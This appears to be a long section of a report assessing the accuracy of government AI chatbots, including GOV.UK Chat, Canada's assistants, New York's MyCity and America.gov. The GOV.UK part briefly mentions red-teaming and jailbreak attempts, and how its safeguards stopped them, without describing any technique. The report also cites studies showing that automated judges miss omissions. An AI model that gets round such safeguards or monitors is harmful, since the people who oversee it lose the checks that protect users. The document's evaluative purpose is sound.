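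Studies of automated reviewers indirectly support the idea that omissions are harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested how well eight versions of an automated judge could tell sound clinical notes from faulty ones. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewing answer keys caught 71% to 86% of the wrong items that researchers had added, but noticed only 10% to 15% of the cases where researchers had removed a correct item. These results don't show how people would perform, but they suggest that it is risky to rely on a second model to find what the first left out.

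*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about AI legal advice and found that, among posts that described a clear consequence, good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1. Such reports can't replace an experiment, because people may prefer to post about successes, and someone who never learned of an exemption would not know to report a bad outcome.

### Low literacy, limited English and urgent need

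The people who most need benefits are poorly represented in this research. Schneiders and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) interviewed ten people about using a chatbot. All had experience of SNAP and household incomes below $50,000, but the study recruited them through a Reddit forum, nine had a degree, and on average they rated their digital skills at 4 out of 5.

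Most of what is known about literacy and language concerns the answers, not the readers. Chen and colleagues report that Nava's chatbot wrote at a 10th to 12th grade level, the last years of American high school, while the recommended level is 8th grade. A caseworker can simplify or translate such an answer, but a claimant using a chatbot alone has no such help. In a trial of Canada's official assistant, 8.4% of questions were in languages other than English and French. The Government of Canada (2025) acknowledged that the answers to these questions were less accurate and described improvements to translation and search.

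Urgency is harder to study, because participants in these experiments answered invented questions for pay and lost nothing if they were wrong. Someone facing eviction might check an answer more carefully because so much depends on it, or less carefully because there is no time. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting the second is more likely, since people who are short of time and know little about a subject are more easily swayed by superficial signs of a good explanation.

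## Government pilots before launch

A pilot, unlike those experiments, lets members of the public ask an unfinished assistant their own questions, and the agency then grades a sample of the answers. The best-documented example is GOV.UK Chat, which the Government Digital Service (GDS) tested for more than two and a half years before opening it to everyone with the GOV.UK app.

### From prototype to public launch

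The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Its report *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of testing. The first three were internal and included red-teaming, in which colleagues from across government tried to provoke unwanted responses. A dozen users tried the tool in the fourth phase, and GDS then invited 1,000 people to a private trial. Of the 157 people in the follow-up survey, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts who marked a sample of answers found that accuracy fell short of the standard required for GOV.UK, though GDS gave no percentage. In a few cases the answers contained made-up information, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

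| Stage | Date | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private trial of the prototype | 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not given |
| Web pilot | From November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot | October 2025, four weeks | 641 | 2,670 |
| Soft launch in the app | From 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 by mid-May | More than 15,000 |
| Official launch in the app | 14 May 2026 | Open to all app users | – |

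The web pilot's opening message offered help with business and trade, but the later results cover all topics. In the app pilot, GDS used a test version of the iPhone app, so nobody with another kind of phone took part.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) announced its decision to release GOV.UK Chat before it published the scores. In December 2025, GDS said in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that the findings of the two pilots justified a public release early the next year. When the government was asked in the House of Lords on 9 March 2026 how accurate the tool was, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that GDS assessed it through "structured user testing and independent evaluation", but she gave no figure and did not name the evaluator. GDS published the scores a week later in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), ten days before the soft launch.

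During the soft launch, GDS added the tool to the app without publicity and watched how people used it. On the day of the official launch, GDS reported "the same level of performance" as in the pilot, again without figures. The app had 563,000 registered users that week (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), and they had to opt in to use Chat.

### What GDS measured

After the 2023 trial, GDS set six criteria for judging each new version, which Government Digital Service lists in its account of the engineering work:

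- **Groundedness:** the answer keeps strictly to the GOV.UK passages that the system retrieved.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the tool handles questions outside its scope correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** the tool performs and answers consistently.
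- **Reputational safety:** the tool has a low risk of producing inappropriate or inaccurate content.

Each change was meant to improve at least one of these without making any other worse. That rules out, for example, raising accuracy by declining more questions.

GDS used three kinds of evaluation. For automated tests, staff wrote questions with ideal answers, ran the questions through the tool, and had a second language model, the judge, compare the tool's answers with the ideal ones. Other automated tests checked a single component, such as whether the system had sorted a question into the right category. The instructions for GDS's testing software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, mention Amazon's Nova models as judges. Claude writes the tool's answers, so using another company's model as the judge reduces the risk of a model rating its own text too highly.

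The second kind was expert review, in which content designers and subject specialists from GDS and other departments read conversation logs and scored the answers. They reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs in the web pilot, and GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot. The third kind, live monitoring, automatically flags possible problems for staff to review. It can reveal faults that testers missed, but usually after somebody has read the answer. It may also miss many omissions, which automated judges were poor at detecting in other studies.

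For the red-teaming, GDS worked with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team of technical specialists. They tried to "jailbreak" the tool, or trick it into producing harmful or inappropriate text. DSIT acknowledged in November 2024 that internal testers had jailbroken an earlier version. Users made 508 jailbreak attempts during the two pilots, and the safeguards stopped all of them.

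None of the 508 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, even if the attempts were typical of those the tool will face. According to the transparency record that DSIT published in October 2025, the institute found the tool resilient overall but could not rule out a successful attack. These tests cover deliberate misuse, so they do not measure how often a claimant with an honest question gets a wrong answer.

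### What the results led GDS to change

The prototype handled GOV.UK content a page at a time and sometimes failed to answer because the relevant page was too long for the model. GDS therefore began splitting pages at their headings. It also reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK to set the search ranking, and rewrote the model's instructions so that answers cite the passages they use and don't contain invented links.

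In the web pilot, some users got no answer because they phrased their questions in ways that the tool couldn't answer with confidence. GDS added a step that sorts each message by intent, so that the tool can handle a greeting, a request for advice and a factual question differently. If a question is ambiguous, the tool can now ask what the user means. GDS hasn't reported how often the tool asks about a relevant circumstance that the user left out, which the tenant in the Heating Grant example needs it to do.

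One automatic check blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another screens the finished text, including for anything that amounts to advice. The line between advice and information is hard to draw in citizens' questions. The government's press release for the launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), gives "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" as an example of a question people can ask. Answering the second half requires a judgement about one person's eligibility.

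GDS also moved from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's Claude, and used Claude Sonnet 4 in the app pilot. It credits the rise in accuracy to its own data scientists and to better models, but hasn't published how much each contributed. An agency that copied the design with a weaker model might not get the same result.

Making the answers more accurate also made them slower. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. When GDS tested different speeds on 144 people, they were more satisfied with faster answers. Displaying the text as the model writes it would make the wait feel shorter, but GDS would have to redesign some of its safety checks first.

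The last set of changes concerned warnings. The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some test users mistakenly thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, some that it couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and some that they would spot any mistake. GDS replaced its written warning page with a series of timed messages that explained hallucination, and just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be inaccurate.

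The GOV.UK app has less room, so the Government Digital Service (GDS) cut the three introductory messages in GOV.UK Chat to one and put the main warnings on three short screens before the chat. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, 2026) says the shorter message is just as clear, but doesn't report how many app users understand the risk.

### What the 90% figure means

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. If the two tests are comparable, the share of faulty answers fell by more than half, from 24% to 10%. But GDS doesn't say whether it used the same questions, subjects or markers both times.

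An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Government Digital Service explains that answers marked inaccurate often addressed only part of a question, so the share of all answers that contain a false statement is probably well below 10%. But a partial answer may leave out the condition that matters. An answer about the Heating Grant that gave the income limit but omitted the exemption would presumably be marked inaccurate, and it should be.

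GDS also reports that the tool answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answered, then 0.88 × 0.90, or about 79%, of in-scope questions got a fully accurate answer. Of every 100 such questions:

- 79 got a fully accurate answer
- 9 got an answer that was wrong or incomplete
- 12 got no answer

GDS doesn't confirm this reading, but the estimate is fairly robust if both figures describe the same questions. In that case, assessors can't have counted unanswered questions as inaccurate, because accuracy could then be no higher than 88%. If they counted all 12 unanswered questions in every 100 as accurate, the 90 counted as accurate would include 78 actual answers.

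The margin of error depends on where the 90% came from. If it came from the 1,338 questions reviewed in the app pilot, the sampling error is about ±1.6 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,338)). The true margin would be somewhat wider because 641 people asked about four questions each, and one person's questions tend to be similar. If it came from GDS's own test questions, the margin depends on how many there were. Staff chose those questions, and they may be easier or harder than the ones the public asks. GDS says only that it used both experts and automated tools.

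The user ratings are much less certain. GDS reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. The app pilot's survey had 45 responses, and these percentages match 33 and 29 out of 45. If the ratings come from that survey, each has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points, too wide to show any improvement on the 2023 ratings.

GDS's accounts omit several things a reader would need to judge the launch, including results by topic and the severity of errors. An average accuracy of 90% could combine 97% on driving licences with 75% on benefits, and even if GDS had reviewed 100 benefits questions, the margin of error on that 75% would be about 8.5 percentage points. Leaving out a link to a form would count as one inaccurate answer, the same as wrongly saying that no tax is due on a house given to a sister, which the tool told the tax group LITRG after launch.

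GDS also keeps its test questions private, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. It says the tool's accuracy is in line with industry benchmarks and higher than that of widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it doesn't name the benchmarks or the assistants. It hasn't said what score the tool had to reach before launch, so outsiders can't tell whether 85% would have delayed the release.

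Any score also applies only to the version of the tool that was tested, and GDS expects to keep changing models. A live assistant can change quickly. The chatbot on America.gov launched on 29 September 2026 and at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including claims about the 2020 election. Within days it had stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

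### Two Canadian chatbots

Canada's federal government has published more detailed results for AI Answers, an assistant that covers its whole website. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and, unlike GOV.UK Chat, searches for and downloads official pages when someone asks a question. The government ran three public trials and had experts from the relevant departments mark some of the answers.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
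|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Questions reviewed | 800 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Fully correct and useful | 66% | 80.5% | Not given |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The government says the first review covered 800 questions, or 13% of the total, but 800 would be 45%. In the third trial, 174 of the reviews were automatic. Accuracy rose from each trial to the next, but by no more than the sampling error, and the topics also changed.

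The published scores can't show which of the two assistants is more reliable, because they are based on different definitions of quality. In the second trial, the Canadian tool was 95% accurate, but only 80.5% of its answers were "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. GOV.UK Chat scored 90% on a strict definition that sounds closer to the golden standard. If the two standards were equivalent, GOV.UK Chat would be the better tool, but an answer could apparently miss the golden standard for lesser faults. In the third Canadian trial, for example, reviewers most often complained that a link led to a general topic page instead of the exact page the user needed.

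Positive feedback fell from 88% to 65% while accuracy rose slightly. The government attributes the drop to more complex questions. Whatever the cause, user feedback is a poor substitute for checking whether the answers are correct.

The trials also revealed practical problems that a benchmark would miss. Some users never answered the tool's clarifying questions, apparently because they didn't scroll down far enough to see them. Follow-up questions produced slightly more errors than first questions. Departments also found faults in their own pages, including outdated instructions for submitting forms to Service Canada, the agency that delivers many benefits. Checking the tool's answers against the website would not have caught answers that repeated these faults. In the second trial, 94 answers in 22 languages other than English and French scored about as well as the rest, an improvement on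 the first trial.

GDS avoids fixes aimed at particular questions because its tool has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. The Canadian team is more willing to make them. It wrote separate instructions for ten institutions, and it added instructions for budget questions within an hour of the government announcing its budget in November 2025. This helps with sudden rule changes, but only when staff know a change is coming.

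Much less is known about Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's tax chatbot. According to the agency's *100-day Service Improvement Plan*, a generative version was already in public beta when the agency widened its range of topics on 7 November 2025, expanding it from about 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports that the agency told Parliament pre-release testing had suggested an accuracy rate of "approximately 90%". For a period, the agency's accuracy threshold for the chatbot had been 70%.

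The 90% accuracy figures for Charlie and GOV.UK Chat may not be comparable. The Canadian agency gave its figure without a definition of accuracy, a number of questions or an answer rate. It also said it couldn't determine exactly how many questions the live chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but if accuracy is near 90%, marking a random sample of 400 transcripts would measure it to within about three percentage points. That would be little work relative to the more than 1.5 million questions Charlie answered between April and August 2025.

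### Whether 90% is enough

The main argument for launching is that many people would otherwise phone, and many callers never get through. The Canada Revenue Agency reports in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, that it answered 37% of calls in late June and early July 2025 and 70% by mid-September, an improvement it credits to extra staff. In October 2025, the auditor general reported that callers who did get through could not count on a correct answer either, after her team tested both the phone agents and the older Charlie. In Britain, some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and the launch press release cites research suggesting that Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. The release also includes a promise to keep helplines open.

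Chat's advantage is smaller for people who would otherwise search the website. DSIT reports that users found Chat faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only "comparable" to using the site's own search box. Chat can, however, combine information from several pages, and every answer links to its sources so that people can check it. Others would ask a commercial chatbot instead, which GDS says would be less accurate.

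Whether Chat helps depends on how many people would find a full and correct answer without it. Let s be that share, and suppose that the 12 in 100 who get no answer from Chat then look for one themselves. With Chat, 79 + 12 × s people in 100 end up with a full and correct answer, compared with 100 × s without it. Chat is better as long as s is below 79 ÷ 88, or about 90%. This rough calculation ignores how serious each error is and assumes that nobody checks a faulty answer.

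For difficult questions, s is probably far below 90%, since the Los Angeles caseworkers got only about half of them right without help. For simple questions, it may be above 90%, since the CIVI volunteers, who could search for as long as they liked, scored 92.7%. An assistant that is 90% accurate on everything would therefore help most people with hard questions and could slightly harm those with easy ones. GDS could measure s using its web pilot, in which 99 people attempted five timed tasks each, but it hasn't published how many they got right.

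Opponents of an early launch argue that a government can't treat its own assistant like any other source. GDS's research found that the crown logo made the tool seem trustworthy and that the GOV.UK name led people to overestimate its accuracy. Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council, commenting on GDS's 2024 design post, asked why GDS would use a tool that could undermine the credibility it had spent years building, and suggested waiting until the technology no longer hallucinated. Kuba Bartwicki, the lead designer, replied that accuracy had improved consistently since 2023 and that testing in the open would reveal weaknesses.

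Bartwicki has a point, since nobody knows when errors will disappear and the internal phases could not have shown how the public phrases its questions. But in open testing some users act on faulty answers, and they legally bear most of the resulting losses. Participants in a pilot have at least agreed to try an experiment. If Chat took over 50,000 calls a day after a national launch, at 90% accuracy, about 5,000 people a day would get a wrong or incomplete answer.

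GDS still calls the tool experimental and warns users of a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy", but the government promises "clear, reliable answers instantly" in the press release and doesn't mention there that answers can be wrong. One faulty answer in ten is a larger risk than either description suggests, even if many of the faults are minor.

CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports that some AI experts in Canada thought it was risky for the tax agency to turn to AI while its own staff struggled to give accurate information. The AI Answers trials give this view some support, since unclear pages led to confusing answers, and the same pages may well confuse staff. But the trials also brought those pages to the departments' attention.

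An agency can launch an assistant on a limited set of subjects. The web pilot of GOV.UK Chat focused on business and trade, and the Canadian tax chatbot started with a third of its current pages. An agency could start with topics where the assistant scores well and mistakes are easy to correct, and hold back those where a missed condition means losing a year's benefit. The Open Data Institute recommends that agencies test a tool rigorously and define its limits before using it. To set limits by topic, an agency needs scores for each topic, based on enough questions to be reliable. These scores will matter more if GDS carries out its plan to let Chat complete simple transactions, because a user who only reads an answer can still check it before acting.

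## Tests of live tools by journalists, charities and researchers

Outsiders can't rerun the British government's tests, because it keeps the questions private. But anyone can ask a live tool a question they already know the answer to and publish the reply. These spot checks test the product that people actually use. They are limited because testers choose the questions, usually ask only a few, and might get different answers an hour later.

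### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to explain the city's rules to business owners. The city called it a pilot and promised "actionable and trusted information" (Allen, 2024, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*). It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*.

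The Markup, a nonprofit news organisation that investigates technology, and THE CITY, a local newsroom, published their own test of the chatbot on 29 March 2024. The reporters asked questions that a shopkeeper, employer or landlord might ask. The table shows three of the answers.

| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords don't have to accept tenants on rental assistance | Since 2008 the city has banned discrimination by lawful source of income, including rental assistance, with some exceptions |
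| Tips | Businesses can take a share of their workers' tips | State labour law forbids it |
| Cash | Businesses can refuse cash | A city law of 2020 requires them to accept it |

All three answers are false statements, the easiest kind of error to detect. Quartz pointed out that the city's own website gave the correct rule on vouchers. The reports don't establish why the tool gave these answers, but two of them look like errors of jurisdiction, in which the tool gave the general American rule instead of the local one. No federal law requires shops to take cash or private landlords to take vouchers, so both answers would have been right in many other American cities. A model that falls back on its training will tend to give the general rule. This doesn't explain the answer on tips, because federal law also stops employers from keeping them.

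City officials had praised the tool only weeks earlier. At a panel in March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." After the test, Mayor Eric Adams admitted the answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but he left the tool online. He said his team had the reporters' findings and would fix the problems. His chief adviser compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that improved after its early days.

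This defence has some merit, and the designers of GOV.UK Chat make a similar case for testing in public. But the British government ran two public pilots and had experts mark the answers before it opened its tool to everyone. New York offered its chatbot to any business owner on an official website, and the people with the most to lose from its answers were workers and tenants who had never used it.

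The city also strengthened the warning. The page had already mentioned that the tool "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new text was more prominent, called the chatbot "a beta product", and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes, contradicting the new warning.

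The tool's answers also varied. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, it said no without qualification. The reporters entered the same question twice, word for word, and both replies were very different from his. They suspected that the city was changing the tool at the time, though a language model's answers can also vary this much by chance.

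The Markup's reports include no results from tests before the launch. The officials and contractors they quote talk about trust and progress, but not measured accuracy. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company Nuvalence worked on the tool, recalled that the question in every conversation with Kim's team was "How do we get to yes?" Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, accused the city of releasing software that was "unproven without oversight", according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The city may have tested the chatbot privately, but if it did, either the tests missed mistakes that reporters found with ordinary questions, or officials knew about the mistakes and launched it anyway.

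The city later improved some answers, but it also seems to have narrowed the range of questions the tool would answer, which may account for part of the improvement. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the tool "functionally unusable" at a press conference on the city's $12 billion budget gap and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had read the reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the test.

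### Tax questions put to GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat went through far more testing than MyCity, and the errors outsiders have found in it are harder to spot. LITRG asked it a series of common tax questions in May 2026, the month of its official launch, and described three of the answers in detail.

The first question was whether someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest needed to file a tax return. The tool correctly gave the threshold for savings income as £10,000. It added that other circumstances can also require a return, encouraged the user to check, and outlined how the government collects tax from people who don't file. The answer was close to ideal, partly because this last point addresses the likely misunderstanding that people who don't need to file a return owe no tax.

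The answer about giving a house to a sister, mentioned earlier, was wrong, because capital gains tax generally applies as if the giver had sold the house at its market value. If the house cost £150,000 and is worth £250,000 on the day of the gift, the giver has made a gain of £100,000, before any reliefs, despite receiving no money. Some givers would owe nothing, for instance because the house had always been their own home, so a good answer would have stated the rule and asked about the house. LITRG doesn't explain where the error came from. Gifts between spouses are normally free of this tax, and the system may have wrongly extended that exemption to a sister.

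For the third question, LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating bills. The tool replied, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But people must repay it if their total taxable income is above £35,000, so a pensioner who also had £2,500 a year in rental income would have to. The tool treated the pension as the person's whole income and failed to ask about any other.

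The reply did go on to suggest checking whether income was over the threshold, and it linked to the right guidance. An examiner using a checklist might therefore pass it, but LITRG worries that people will read only the first line. The IRS tool had the same fault when its answer seemed to allow a deduction for an MBA and corrected this only further down the page. Far less money is at stake here than with the house, since a winter fuel payment is worth a few hundred pounds at most.

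LITRG concluded that the tool's accuracy on tax was probably below the 90% that the government reports for all subjects, but stressed that its own sample was much smaller. It doesn't say how many questions it asked, which makes its result hard to compare with the official figure. If it asked 20, a tool that is 90% accurate would give at least one faulty answer about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), so a couple of faulty answers would be consistent with that figure. Five or more would be harder to reconcile with it, because a 90% accurate tool would give that many only about 4% of the time.

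*The model is not the service* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, cites what may be the clearest omission, which The Times reported around the launch of GOV.UK Chat. Someone had asked the tool about tax-free childcare, a government top-up to parents' childcare payments, and what would happen if an income of £99,000 rose by £1,000. The tool reportedly replied that the person would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

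Parents lose the support when their expected adjusted net income, which counts more than salary, goes over £100,000. Exactly £100,000 is within the limit, so the tool's conclusion could be right. But the user had asked specifically about a rise in income, and the tool didn't mention the limit, even though an extra pound of savings interest would put them over it. The tool can ask clarifying questions, and it should have asked about other income here.

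Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the tool had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was far more accurate than the human equivalent. Bearing & Course Advisory objects that a member of staff can ask for more information, look up the person's records or pass the case to a specialist, so a single answer from a chatbot isn't equivalent to one from an official. The objection is fair, but a hurried adviser may do none of these things. To support Murray's claim, the government would have to put the same questions to its helplines and mark the answers by the same standard. Official auditors have tested some phone lines this way.

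### America.gov in its first two days

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, with an AI chatbot built on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Journalists began testing it the same day, and most asked about politics because its answers were contradicting the president.

In one of the more systematic early tests, Gounder (2026), a doctor, put 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects to America.gov for CBS News. Her article, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, reported both right and wrong answers. The government promises that America.gov answers "only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies that report to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines. Unlike most testers, Gounder could check answers against medical evidence, which can reveal errors in the official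 pages themselves. Tax specialists who know the statute can do the same for tax guidance.

Another early review, by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, covered immigration and elections. It found that the chatbot "generally provided evidence-based answers backed by government records", The Straits Times reports. The review looked at political claims about immigration, which are very different from questions about whether a particular immigrant can work or claim food assistance. The early coverage also concentrated on politics and health, and offers almost no evidence on how well the tool answers questions about a person's own benefits or tax.

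The journalists did document instability. The table combines reports from three sources, including *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) and *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026).

| When | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices come down? | Answered, with official data | Legum |
| 29 September, afternoon | The same | Refused | Legum |
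| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answered | Legum |
| 29 September | Was there widespread fraud in the 2020 election? | Answered | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | The same | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020? | Refused | Lotz |
| 30 September, late afternoon | The same | Answered | Lotz |

The evidence doesn't settle whether Legum was right to conclude that the administration had censored the chatbot. On 30 September, Lotz and an editor in New Jersey got refusals while a colleague in Arkansas got an answer. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that when a question is close to the model's limit for political content, chance may determine whether it gets an answer. The two underlying models may also treat the question differently, or the site may be reusing stored answers, which can be kept for up to two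 hours, according to the site. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be the cause but added that hidden instructions might be steering answers towards what the president wants.

The White House replied only that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give accurate and reliable information. Lotz also asked the General Services Administration, a federal agency, about the tool's guardrails, but it did not immediately respond.

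Asking a chatbot the same question once on each of two days reveals little about whether the system has changed. If the chatbot randomly refuses a borderline question half the time, a tester who asks it once on Tuesday and once on Wednesday has a one in four chance of seeing an answer followed by a refusal, even if nobody has touched the system. Ten answers on Tuesday followed by ten refusals on Wednesday would be much stronger evidence of a change, since chance alone would produce that about once in a million tries. This calculation assumes that each reply is independent. If the site stores answers for two hours, ten identical questions asked within ten minutes may produce only one independent reply, so the tester has to spread them out.

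The same problem affects questions about entitlements. "Would I get it?" is close to the line between information and advice, so a tool that screens out advice may answer it for one claimant and refuse it for the next. A test result from September is also weak evidence of how the system behaves in December if the operator has changed its instructions in between. Reliability will matter more in 2027, when the government plans to let people complete forms and applications through the site.

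### Voting questions in ten states

The largest of these outside tests concerns voting. Voting rules, like benefit rules, differ by state, depend on a person's circumstances and change often. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six general-purpose assistants in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation.

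After consulting current and former election officials, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. They also wrote five loaded questions per state, built on false or misleading claims. They asked six models each question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search switched on, and collected 2,400 responses. For the ordinary questions, they first compiled full answers from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes. A language model flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then assigned every response to a category by hand.

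One of their categories consists largely of answers that get the main point right but omit a required step, so a voter could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. It also includes vague and hedged answers.

In English, 71% of answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete and 18% were outdated or wrong, which leaves about 27% incomplete or unclear. The next table gives the share of accurate and complete answers for each model.

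| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Each percentage is based on 150 answers, so the margin of error is about five to eight points. The gap in English between the first two models and the other four is too wide to be due to chance, but the order within each group could easily change in a second run. Meta's figures are also less comparable because the researchers had to type the questions into its chatbot by hand, whereas they reached the other five models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards built into the consumer apps.

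de la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of the English answers, the outdated and inaccurate ones, could meaningfully mislead voters. By their own definition, however, an incomplete answer could also cost someone a vote. Some of the missing details were merely useful, so the true share of harmful answers in this test lies somewhere between 12% and 29%.

Their most instructive finding on omissions comes from Utah, where voters must write four identifying digits on a mail ballot. If a voter forgets them, the ballot can still be counted, because officials can check the signature instead. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. The rule was also relevant to three other questions about voting by mail, but only 9 of the 36 responses to those mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. The models could evidently find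 the exception, but their responses seldom mentioned it to a voter who, like the tenant in the Heating Grant example, didn't know to ask.

Recent changes in the law caused many of the outright errors. In Arizona, a voter whose ballot signature didn't match the official record had five calendar days after the election on Tuesday, 3 November 2026 to fix the mismatch, so the deadline was Sunday the 8th. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days in at least one language. A voter who followed the old rule could have turned up on Tuesday the 10th, two days late. In Pennsylvania, all six models stated in at least one language that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

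The spread in scores between models suggests why they gave wrong answers. In Arizona no model got more than 70% of its answers right, and the scores were close together, so the researchers suspected that good current information was hard for any model to find. In Ohio the scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was available to a model that searched and read well. Election offices can make current information easier to find by removing old pages and documents from their websites, but improving how well models search and read is up to the developers.

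The weaker results in Spanish are harder to explain. De la Fuente suggested in an interview that the models have fewer Spanish sources to draw on, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Yet the study found a similar mix of sources in both languages, and the Spanish answers were just as long. When an answer had no citation, the model had probably not searched. These answers generally did badly, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were complete. Skipped searches may explain part of the gap. Canada's official assistant showed no such gap in its second trial.

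The models handled the loaded questions much better, rejecting the false or misleading claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones. Journalists have debunked most of these claims many times, so the models had plenty of material to draw on, but fact-checks don't cover details like the deadline for correcting a signature.

The test is already out of date for at least one product. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that in October the company connected ChatGPT to voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials and tracks changes. This should help with the outdated deadlines that the study found, but a new test would be needed to confirm that.

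### From single errors to error rates

None of these tests measures how often the public gets a wrong answer. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because the rules had changed recently or were in dispute, and they warn against treating the results as typical of the country. Journalists also have a reason to publish the worst answers, because correct ones aren't newsworthy. LITRG, however, described a good answer alongside the bad ones. Real users may get worse answers than testers, who know which facts to put in the question, or better ones if they ask a follow-up.

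The scoring rule can change the result even more than the choice of questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI that put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four leading chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed once the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. The States United Democracy Center (2026) used a different measure. It examined nearly 1,000 responses and found that the chatbots sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time, though an answer without that referral can still be correct.

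A spot check is much stronger evidence that a particular kind of error exists than of how common it is. One answer that tells landlords to turn away tenants with vouchers is enough to refute a promise of trusted information, however many other answers were correct. Outside testers may know things that an agency's markers do not. A tax adviser knows to ask about a gift because it can be taxable, whereas a marker who compares the answer with a single page of guidance may not notice what is missing. A published example also shows how serious an error is, which an average score of 90% does not.

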